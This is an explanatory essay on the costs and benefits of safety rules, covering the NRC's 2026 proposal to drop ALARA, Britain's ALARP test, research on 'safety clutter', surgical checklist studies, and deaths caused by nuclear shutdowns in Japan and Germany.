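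If LNT is true, averting one rem prevents the same amount of cancer whether the starting dose was high or low, so an operator can't tell from the biology when to stop reducing doses. The fuel tank was different, because each metre of margin did less than the one before, and the benefit soon fell below the cost. For radiation, the stopping point has to come from the cost of each further reduction, which usually rises as doses fall.

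The word "reasonably" was supposed to give the duty to reduce radiation doses a stopping point. In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", and it later changed the wording to "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The American definition requires every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, taking into account the state of technology and the cost of improvements relative to their benefits. Under this definition, ALARA is the test for an excessive margin, applied to radiation.

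### When "reasonable" means "affordable"

"Reasonable" has no number attached, so an operator or inspector can take it to mean either "worth the money" or "within this company's means". A shield that costs $50,000 and prevents $10,000 worth of harm isn't worth the money for any company. But if "reasonable" means "affordable", a prosperous company has to buy it anyway.

Jack Devanney, whose company designs reactors, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* that American regulators have treated safety measures as reasonable if they are affordable. The economist John Cochrane endorsed the argument, and his *Nuclear power and growth* (2021) quotes a summary of it by the writer Jason Crawford. According to the summary, regulators consider nuclear power's costs reasonable while they roughly match its competitors', and any technology that makes it cheaper gives regulators "more room and more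 excuse" to demand more safety. If so, nuclear power could never become cheaper than coal or gas.

The written rules instead weigh costs against benefits to the public, and the price of coal is not a factor. The NRC converts radiation doses into dollars by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the cancer risk per rem, and neither number rises when a utility makes more money.

One part of the rules has even become looser over time. A 2022 NRC report, *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, describes the test for equipment that treats a reactor's routine releases. Once the doses from those releases are no more than 3 millirem a year through liquids and 5 through gases, operators need not add equipment that costs more than $1,000 per person-rem averted. (A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.) The NRC adopted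 the $1,000 figure in 1975 as an "interim measure" and has never raised it. Inflation has since removed more than four fifths of its value, so operators can now turn down equipment they would once have had to buy.

ALARA is also narrower than Crawford's summary implies, because it concerns doses from normal operation. It can't explain the part of the rise in construction costs that came from protections against accidents, such as the separate cable routes that followed the Browns Ferry fire.

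The critics have a stronger case about how people apply the duty. When the NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, it insisted that operators had only to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it stood by that description but conceded that practice had departed from it. Operators had come to believe they should use any available way of reducing a dose, however little it achieved. Enforcement could also be inconsistent, which gave them a reason to be cautious. The NRC added that companies' own benchmarks for spending to avert a person-rem generally "significantly exceed" its official value.

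That last fact fits Devanney's account, but the 2022 report gives a more ordinary explanation, attributing the higher benchmarks to labour costs and a shortage of workers. An employee who gets close to the dose limit can't keep working in radioactive areas, so the company has to find somebody else. Averting a rem may therefore save the company wages as well as protect the employee's health.

The NRC expects its 2026 proposal, which would drop ALARA and relax several other rules, to save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's ninety-odd power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" compared with operating costs and could vanish if workers asked for higher pay to accept higher doses. The estimate leaves out effects that the NRC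 could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more than existing plants do. Still, such small savings are very hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA absorbed every gain from cheaper technology and made nuclear power uncompetitive.

### One measure, costed

In its 2022 report, the NRC valued a person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. It multiplied a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million by a fatal cancer risk of 0.00058 per rem, a slightly higher coefficient than the one above. The NRC used the same $5,200 figure in its July 2026 proposal.

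To see how the test works, suppose twenty workers have to repair a pump and each will receive 0.3 rem, for a total of 6 person-rem. Lead shielding around the pump would halve that to 3 person-rem. But the crew installing and removing the shielding would receive 0.5 person-rem, so the net reduction is 2.5 person-rem. The shielding costs $18,000.

2.5 × $5,200 = $13,000

The shielding fails the test because it costs $5,000 more than the value of the dose it averts. It would prevent 0.00145 expected deaths, or about one death per 690 such jobs, at about $12.4 million per death prevented.

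However, the US Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at $14.2 million. At that value, a person-rem is worth about $8,200, the averted dose is worth about $20,600, and the same shielding passes the test. The $5,200 figure also covers only fatal cancers, and including nonfatal ones would raise it further. A dollar figure does give "reasonable" a stopping point, but someone has to keep it up to date. The NRC has a poor record of doing so. Before $5,200, it used $2,000, which it set in 1995 and did not adjust for inflation for more than two decades.

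### The American attempt to drop ALARA

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations. Section 5(b) required it to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The order described the two standards as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and objected that they made plants protect people against doses below natural levels. But if LNT is right, an extra 10 millirem adds the same risk however much radiation a person already receives from rocks and cosmic rays. The comparison with natural radiation helps show that the added risk is small, but a small risk may still be worth removing if the remedy is cheap.

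The Energy Department acted first, taking ALARA out of its rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The department regulates its own reactors and some that contractors run.

The NRC covers far more, including commercial reactors and most other civilian uses of radioactive material, such as those in hospitals. Its proposal, released on 1 July 2026, kept LNT and the annual dose limits. The agency said no alternative to LNT had enough scientific support to base rules on. It also declined to set a dose below which cancer risk counts as zero, citing a 2020 analysis that put any such threshold at 1 rem or less, well under the 5 rem that workers may receive in a year.

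The NRC proposed deleting ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", from all its regulations and guidance. It considered clarifying the word "reasonable" instead, but decided that this would not solve the problem for long. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, NRC chairman Nieh defends fixed thresholds as an improvement on an "open-ended expectation" that doses should always come down further.

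The replacement is a "graded approach to dose management", in which an operator's duties grow as the expected dose passes certain points.

| Expected dose per year | What applies |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 100 millirem | The operator must train the worker |
| Worker, above 500 millirem | The operator must monitor that worker's dose |
| Worker, above 5 rem | The operator must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
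| Public, below 25 millirem | The operator need not analyse further reductions |
| Public, 25 millirem or more | The operator can use a cost-benefit test to decide on further reductions |

*The rows on public doses describe one acceptable way to comply. Source: NRC.*

The lawyers Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) point out in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the duties at 100 and 500 millirem are already law. The proposed overhaul would change how much an operator may leave undone. In forthcoming guidance, the NRC plans to accept a cost above $5,200 per person-rem as sufficient reason to reject a measure.

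The NRC (2026) told the public that its proposal would maintain existing dose limits. The proposal does keep the standard annual limits, but it adds exceptions. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, provided the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. Operators could also apply for higher public limits case by case, without the present ceiling of 500 millirem. The constraint on radioactive releases would also rise, from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Under LNT, that would raise the extra risk of fatal cancer from about 0.04% to 0.09% for somebody who received the maximum for 70 years.

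In July the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months" (McDermott, 2026, *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*). Public comments closed on 31 August. The rule was probably still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different one, on the use of test data from government reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that second rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

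### What the objectors want to keep

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, sees no technical or practical reason for the change. In its *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, objected that workers and the public could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". Higher doses do mean more cancers if LNT is right, and the NRC has kept LNT. But ALARA also lets operators leave some risk in place to save money, as Lyman acknowledges. He told McDermott that people wrongly believe ALARA demands the lowest possible dose at any cost, and that the NRC should improve ALARA rather than eliminate it.

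So both sides think costs count, but they disagree about whether an operator whose doses are already low should still have to look for cheap ways to lower them. The objectors seem to deserve more attention than the NRC gave them, because a threshold fits awkwardly with the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose. Suppose 1,000 people near a facility each receive 20 millirem a year, or 20 person-rem in all. A $10,000 filter that halved their doses would avert 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000 at the NRC's own price. Since nobody's dose reaches 25 millirem, the operator would not have to do the calculation that shows the filter is worth buying.

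Such bargains may be rare. When the government set the present constraint on releases to the air, it drew on studies of 412 facilities. Most gave no neighbour more than 1 millirem a year, and none gave more than 10. Relaxing a constraint that nobody breaches does little harm but also saves little money. Bahadori still sees a drawback to relaxing it, because very low limits make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours.

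The limit for workers is a more serious worry. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year, while the American limit is 5. The NRC had earlier declined to adopt the lower figure, partly because workers already received less than that. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that ALARA had kept average doses well below the limit, and that without it the United States may need to adopt the international figure. Her argument is a good one. A high limit matters little while ALARA keeps doses far below it, but the NRC now proposes to remove ALARA and leave the limit unchanged.

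Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that companies will go on reducing doses anyway. They have a motive, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Higley also gave an example that favours the critics of ALARA. A worker in a full protective suit and respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the small dose the suit prevents.

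Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports a graded approach but doubts that it will remove judgement. She told Nuclear News that some of the changes might be "just a different type of subjectivity". She would start monitoring individual workers at 100 millirem rather than 500, and does not see how the NRC can stretch the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

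### Britain's test of gross disproportion

British safety law has a similar duty, to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but it is weighted towards safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if it can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

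The judges did not say how large a disproportion has to be to count as gross. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, has cited factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to about 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. With a factor of 3, the operator of the pump would have to pay up to $39,000 for shielding that averts $13,000 worth of dose. The $18,000 shielding, which failed the American test, would easily pass the British one.

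With any factor above 1, operators must buy some protection that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. That can be sensible if the estimate of harm may be too low, for the same reason that an unsure depot manager should choose a wider margin. But the estimates are often cautious already. Suppose an analyst assumes that a neighbour lives at the plant's fence and receives five times the dose of any real neighbour. With a factor of 10 on top, the operator might have to spend fifty times what removing the real risk is worth.

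In 2025 the British government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to look for this kind of excess. Its final report, published that November, concluded that a risk-averse culture had put process ahead of results and helped to make British nuclear projects exceptionally expensive. Its most famous example is the Hinkley Point C power station in Somerset, whose builders face a bill of about £700 million for measures to protect fish from the cooling-water intakes. The developer estimates that one of these measures, an underwater loudspeaker system, would save about one salmon every twelve years and several hundred other fish a year, mostly shad.

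The example is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The loudspeakers account for only a small part of the £700 million, so dividing the full cost by the number of salmon saved is unfair. The requirement also comes from wildlife law, not ALARP, and an operator can't escape it just by showing that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If anything, the case illustrates what can happen when a duty to protect has no cost test. The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle within days and promised a plan to carry them out.

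## Safety work that does not make anyone safer

The loudspeakers at Hinkley Point would save some fish, but organisations also do safety work that seems to have no benefit at all, such as filling in forms that nobody will read. In 2018 the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named such work "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that pile up in the name of safety but do not make operations safer.

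In the fuel tank example, clutter would be a metre of margin that costs $60,000 a year and does not change the chance of an overflow. It would fail the test whatever price we put on a death. Clutter ought therefore to be the least controversial kind of excess, but someone has to show that the effect is zero.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and training courses, from "the safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It may also prevent injuries, but that is only part of its purpose.

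### How clutter builds up

The 2018 paper gives three sources of clutter: duplication, generalisation and over-specification.

Duplication means doing the same job twice. In a talk recorded in Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), David Provan described a company that made drivers list their route and rest stops on a form before each trip for a manager to sign. A couple of years later, the company fitted its vehicles with trackers, which a control centre watched day and night, but the drivers kept filling in the form. When Provan asked why, staff said they needed to know where people were, then realised they already knew from the trackers.

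Generalisation means applying a rule to work that doesn't carry the risk it was written for. Many companies require a written permit for dangerous jobs. If permits seem to work, a manager may decide to require them for every job. According to Provan, workers then fill in five or ten times as many, become very quick at it, and stop treating the dangerous fifth of their jobs differently from the rest. If this is right, the extra permits waste time and weaken the useful ones.

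Over-specification means giving far more detail than a task needs. *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to Rae and Provan's podcast The Safety of Work, mentions a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path. The weedkiller was biodegradable and sold in any supermarket.

Clutter then stays, for much the same reason that nuclear rules did. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, reports in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that the organisations the Griffith team studied demanded no evidence before adding a safety activity but strong evidence before removing one. Such evidence rarely exists, because hardly anyone has tested whether common safety practices work.

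Regulators are not the only culprits. Provan cited a 2014 report by the consultants Deloitte Access Economics, which found that companies impose about two thirds of their requirements on themselves. (Some of these may be guesses at what a regulator or a court would want to see.)

The 2018 paper bases its theory on what the researchers found inside the organisations they studied. This is a good way to discover how clutter arises, but it can't show how common clutter is, or whether there would be just as many accidents without it. The examples are also memorable partly because they are absurd, such as a 28-page guide to spraying weeds, and most safety work is harder to judge.

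Many mines and building sites use a "Take 5", a card on which workers note the hazards of a job before starting it. Managers at one mine told Provan that the system worked well, citing the hundreds of cards people filled in each day. Provan and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken but the job had to be done, so the worker did it, and ticked the boxes from then on.

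At a mine in Papua New Guinea, the managers wanted to scrap the cards as clutter because they were in English, which the workers didn't speak. But the supervisors, who did speak English, each sat down with ten or twelve workers before the shift and asked every one what to write. Provan called it the best conversation of its kind he had seen in 20 years. Neither story is a controlled comparison, but anyone who judged the cards by their text alone would have missed the value of the conversations at the second mine.

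Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, studied the cards more systematically on a large construction project. They looked for each way a card might prevent accidents, such as by improving planning or making workers more alert, and found no evidence for any of them. The cards did provide a trail that an auditor could follow. Dunham, in *Failing to check the box*, also lists demonstrating "due diligence" among the reasons companies use them, which might explain why companies would keep the cards even if they prevent no accidents.

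### When a document counts as proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a good account of how this happens, though she studied job discrimination rather than accidents. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race or sex but included little detail on how to comply. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office and a complaints procedure. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these from firm to firm until they looked like what any responsible employer would have. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether they worked.

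Edelman set out the full argument in *Working Law* (2016). The structures are symbolic compliance when they satisfy a judge or an auditor without changing the conduct the law was meant to change. In an earlier study, *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

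Edelman thought the structures were sometimes useful, since a complaints office can help people who complain. Judges do not always accept them, either. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. A policy and a complaints procedure can help to show that care. But in one of the cases that established the defence, the city of Boca Raton in Florida lost because it had never circulated its policy to its beach lifeguards.

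A legal duty to reduce risks "as far as is reasonably practicable" doesn't specify which precautions a company must take. A building firm can't easily prove that it took every reasonable one, so it learns to produce long, signed documents instead. An auditor who visits for a day can check the signatures in an hour, but has no way to check whether workers clipped on their harnesses last month.

The last step of Edelman's account, in which a court accepts the structure as proof, seems weaker for safety than for discrimination. Lingard reports in *What is safety clutter, really?* that people in construction write a great deal of paperwork to defend against prosecution, but admit that the protection is largely illusory. Provan pointed out that the paperwork can even help the prosecution. If a company's rules require a card before every job, and nobody filled one in on the day of the accident,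 the company has documented its own failure. Clients and auditors may accept the paperwork for years, but after a death a court examines what the company actually did.

### Spending a lot and protecting little

Imagine two fuel depots that each give up $180,000 a year for safety, where an overflow would cost $10 million. The first keeps three metres of its tank empty, at a cost of $60,000 a metre, and has a 1% chance of an overflow each year. The second keeps only one metre empty and spends the remaining $120,000 on forms, meetings and audits that change nothing, so its chance of an overflow is 4%. The second depot does too much safety work and still isn't safe enough. If it dropped that work and kept two more metres empty, it would cut its expected losses by $300,000 a year at no extra cost.

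If a new manager orders a one-third cut, the effect on safety depends on what is cut. Dropping half of the forms and meetings would save $60,000 and do no harm. Giving up the empty metre would save the same amount but double the chance of an overflow. It may still be the easier choice, because no auditor has asked to see that metre.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a "safety case" for the Nimrod, a structured argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe to fly. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards open.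 Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger in time.

Critics of safety bureaucracy and people who think safety gets too little effort could both rightly cite the Nimrod. The paperwork was worse than useless if it reassured anyone who might otherwise have looked at the fuel pipes. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for the general problem of people drawing assurance from a safety activity that doesn't justify it.

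We can learn little about a company's safety from the size of its safety budget. Nor can a critic show that the safety margin is too wide just by showing that the budget has doubled. To support their claims, both the company and the critic would have to find out what the money buys.

### Building sites in Australia and the United States

Construction employs 9% of Australian workers but accounted for 23% of deaths at work in 2023, despite decades of safety paperwork. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people about why, from contractors, clients, regulators, trade unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. (The work is dangerous to begin with, so the figures don't show that the paperwork is useless. They do show that the industry has plenty of real risk left to reduce.)

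Several interviewees complained about the "safe work method statement", a document that describes the risks of a job and how to control them. A union representative said that the law requires these statements only for high-risk work, yet firms also use them for parking the car and walking to the front gate. Others described statements of 30 pages or more. A consultant explained that people add something after each incident and nobody takes anything out. The employers' representative said that workers had stopped reading statements that now ran to 60 or 90 pages, so firms also gave them Take 5 cards covering the same hazards.

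All this takes up the time of people whose job is to prevent accidents. One contractor had nine audits in 20 days. Another said that in some weeks administration took up 70% of the time, leaving 30% for seeing what was happening on site.

The evidence consists of only eighteen people's opinions, and the funders included large building contractors, who would save money if there were less paperwork. But the union representatives, whose members get hurt when protection fails, made many of the same complaints.

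*Safety clutter*, a 2026 University of Colorado study by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, draws on three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts and about 200 hours that one researcher spent shadowing crews on 11 sites. One crew sat through three meetings between 6:25 and 9:25 a.m. before starting work. An online hazard form took 45 minutes, and many of its steps had nothing to do with the job.

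Their main conclusion is that people should apply the word "clutter" to features of an activity, not the whole activity. For example, one permit needed signatures from four departments, though only one signatory had any relevant oversight. The sensible remedy is to keep the permit and drop the other three signatures. They call this kind of clutter "conditional" because a better design would make the activity useful. "Pure" clutter can't be repaired because it rests on a false assumption or on conditions that no longer exist. Their example is using a firm's overall injury rate, which includes many minor injuries, to judge the risk of deaths.

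This seems more useful than a list of bad practices, and it fits Provan's two mines. But Raheemy and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether any activity prevents injuries. They recorded what experienced people regard as waste, and experienced people can misjudge protection in a predictable way, because a foreman notices the 45 minutes on every shift but has no way of knowing whether they prevented an accident. Before the fire at Browns Ferry, an electrician might well have called separate cable routes wasteful.

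That uncertainty is one reason firms hesitate to cut. Provan often asks people what stops them from removing something they know is ineffective. About two thirds mention legal liability, and the other third fear removing something that does protect people. One regulator told Lim and colleagues that firms keep old procedures because they fear being blamed if an accident follows a change. Clients can also insist on the paperwork, so a contractor may be unable to drop it alone.

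People reasonably fear that cutting safety work will remove real protection, because almost nobody has tested what happens afterwards. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* project, at the University of Colorado, plans field experiments to give companies evidence they can cite when "daring to remove something". Until there are more such trials, much of the case against safety paperwork will rest on the judgement of the people who have to fill it in.

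### The surgical checklist

In *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023) surveyed health staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork and duplicated tasks as low value. Unlike construction, medicine also has large studies of deaths before and after a new safety practice is introduced. The most famous of these studies concern a checklist for surgery.

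The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, asks about allergies, checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and counts the sponges. Everyone also gives their name and role.

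In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards.

Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) published *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. The province had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and nearly all said they used it almost every time. The study compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted its checklist.

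| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

*Deaths and complications within 30 days of surgery; the 2009 study counted only those in hospital. The Ontario rates allow for differences between patients.*

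Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals but by less than a tenth in Ontario, where the decrease could easily have been due to chance and complications barely changed.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist on paper but not in practice. The American surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study. Ticking a box for antibiotics doesn't prevent infections unless somebody gives the antibiotics. The hospitals reported their own compliance figures, and the study had no observers in the operating rooms. When Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in British hospitals, they found that teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of them but the final check in only 9%. If Leape is right, Ontario is a clear case of symbolic compliance, because the hospitals gave the province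 the figures it asked for without adopting the practice.

The 2009 study may instead have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement at the eight hospitals would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The staff also knew researchers were watching. The fall in deaths was clearest at the four poorer hospitals, while at the four richer ones it was small enough to be chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths and complications to prevent, and some of their surgeons probably did most of the checks already.

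Later studies support a mixture of the two. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, which makes it less likely that other improvements explain the results. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of training and coaching around the checklist. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and complete it are probably better run, which may explain some of the difference. The checklist still seems able to help where teams take it seriously, though perhaps by much less than half.

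The Ontario result also doesn't show that the checklist is clutter there. The study could rule out a halving of deaths but not a 20% fall, and a far smaller effect would be worth having. Suppose the checklist takes a few minutes of operating-room time, costing $200 per operation. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, the checklist pays for itself if it saves one patient in 71,000. In three months of Ontario surgery, that would be one or two patients, compared with about 700 who died, and a study of this size couldn't detect so small a difference.

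The weakness of this argument is that it would defend almost any form that is quick to fill in. Nobody can rule out that a fifth signature on a permit saves one life in 71,000 either. The checklist has better support because we can explain how it would work (a patient who gets antibiotics on time is less likely to get an infection) and because a randomised trial found fewer complications. A fifth signature usually has no such explanation or trial to support it.

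### What the records are for

Defenders of paperwork also reply that a record may be useful long after the job it describes. The large studies of radiation workers depend on doses that employers measured and recorded over decades. Writing down a worker's dose in 1965 did nothing to protect that worker then, but such records have since become some of the best evidence we have about whether low doses are dangerous. Benson's comparison of reactors also relied on old reports, many of them about events that did not matter at the time.

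Records also let other people hold a company to account. Without them, an injured worker may be unable to show that the firm knew about a broken machine, and an inspector has to take the manager's word. Provan warns that paperwork can help the prosecution, which is a reason for a company to want less of it but a benefit to everyone else.

These are good arguments for records that are true and will be used, but they are much weaker for the records in the construction studies. A supervisor told Raheemy and colleagues that management kept pushing for more near-miss reports, so a dozen came in each week, too many to read. Another firm kept its "lessons learned" in quarterly files with no index, and people gave up because a search brought up hundreds of results.

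Safety paperwork can also shift blame onto the wrong person. Union representatives told Lim and colleagues that employers use signed documents to protect themselves, arguing that a worker who signed the procedure is to blame. Dunham makes the same complaint about pre-task cards in British Columbia, calling them "gotcha" cards. Workers who know this will write whatever is least likely to be used against them, which also makes the cards useless for learning.

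How many records a firm should collect depends on their purpose. A mine that wants to understand its hazards would learn more from fifty honest cards a month than from 8,000 ticked ones, and its supervisors would have time to read them. But researchers need a dose record for every worker, including the thousands to whom nothing happened.

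## When a precaution causes harm or withholds a benefit

A hazard card that nobody reads wastes a worker's time but does little other harm. Some precautions are more harmful because they expose people to a different danger or take away something that was keeping them alive.

Suppose a new rule makes the fuel depot keep two more metres of its tank empty. The depot now needs more deliveries, so more tanker lorries drive through the village, and eventually one hits somebody. The extra traffic is a substitute risk, a danger that people face because a rule has restricted another one. The rule also has a forgone benefit, the heating fuel that the depot can no longer store. In a hard winter the depot may run out, and somebody may die in a cold house.

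To find out whether the rule saves lives, we have to subtract both kinds of death:

net deaths averted = *A* − *S* − *B*

Here *A* is the number of deaths the precaution prevents, *S* is the number caused by substitute risks, and *B* is the number caused by losing the benefit. If the rule prevents six deaths from fire in a century, while the lorries cause two and the cold causes one, it saves a net three lives. If the lorries cause six deaths instead, the rule causes one more death than it prevents.

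Researchers can often estimate *S* and *B* afterwards from death records. *A* is much harder to estimate because it concerns accidents that didn't happen. So even an excellent study of a precaution's side effects can leave open whether the precaution was a mistake, because that judgment depends on what the researchers or their readers assume about *A*.

### Cold homes in Japan

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose sea defences were too low to stop the wave. By May 2012 all the country's reactors had stopped. Power companies burned more imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose.

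*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether people died because they were using less heating. Most heating in Japan runs on electricity. The study uses monthly figures from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014 and relies on the fact that electricity prices rose much more in some regions than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% around Tokyo, which had depended heavily on nuclear power, but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had hardly used it.

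They found that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3% after a delay of two months, which is roughly how long people take to receive a bill and react to it. Each extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028%, and a 10% price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect. From this they calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of Japan was similar, the national total was over 4,500.

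These totals are less certain than the individual steps. The last step has a standard error of about a third of the estimate, so with that uncertainty alone, the figure for the cities could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 2,200. The economists also counted only hours below freezing, the one temperature band in which prices had a clear effect. Hours between 0 and 4°C were about five times as common, and for those the estimate was that deaths fell when prices rose, although this could easily be chance. Including that estimate would have more than cancelled the 1,280. Leaving it out is defensible, because it's hard to see why more expensive heating would save lives at 3°C, but the total depends on that choice.

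The figure may be too low in other respects, because it counts deaths from cold but not deaths from the smoke from burning extra coal, oil and gas, which is the substitute risk in this case.

Neidell and colleagues compared their national estimate of 4,500 deaths with the deaths from the accident, which were a projected 130 from radiation and 1,232 that officials had attributed to the evacuation by March 2015. The comparison depends on extrapolating to the whole country, because the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities are fewer than the accident's total of 1,362. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, suggested in its abstract that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident. In the revised version, the comparison appears only in the text.

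This comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could not prevent deaths from an accident that had already happened. The answer depends on how many people the other reactors would have killed if they had kept running. If another accident would have killed as many people as Fukushima did, the shutdown prevented as many deaths as it caused only if it stopped more than three accidents in four years, which seems very unlikely. If another accident might have killed 45,000, because the wind was blowing towards a large city, a 10% chance of one in those four years would have been enough.

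Few people would put the chance that high now. But in 2011 the Japanese government had just learned that its safety assumptions were wrong at one plant and had not yet checked the others. A pause to check them is easier to defend than one lasting several years, and the study's figure covers both.

### Coal in Germany

Germany also reacted to Fukushima, closing several reactors in 2011 and scheduling the rest for closure. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) summarises the effects that Deschenes, Stephen Jarvis and Akshaya Jha estimated.

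To estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, researchers trained a machine-learning model on German data from 2010 to 2019. The model predicted how much electricity each power plant would produce in a given hour, based on demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and grid limits. The researchers then ran it with the closed reactors still working and compared the cases with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap left by the reactors, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

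The cost came to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The first version of the study, in 2019, estimated a cost of about $12 billion and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The estimate has changed considerably and its current range is wide, but the cost is large in every version.

Suppose a severe accident would cost €200 billion. Spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year on the closures would then be justified only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had a severe accident every 25 to 67 years. The world's reactors have had about one per 5,000 or more years of operation, counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every 500 years or so. The phase-out therefore costs far more than the accidents it prevents, and it would still cost more if an accident cost €500 billion. At €2 trillion, it would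 come close to being justified.

Deschenes acknowledges that the benefits of the phase-out, which include less nuclear waste and fewer accidents, are hard to measure. Deschenes also suggests that the policy remained popular (81% of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey) because people can see a nuclear accident and remember Chernobyl, but can't trace a death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

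*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates a much larger total of 24,000 early deaths from the extra coal burning. That is about 1,600 a year since 2011, compared with 1,100 in the economists' first version, though Germany closed more reactors in the later years. WePlanet's figure is an advocate's estimate, and the economists' work is a better guide to the size of the effect.

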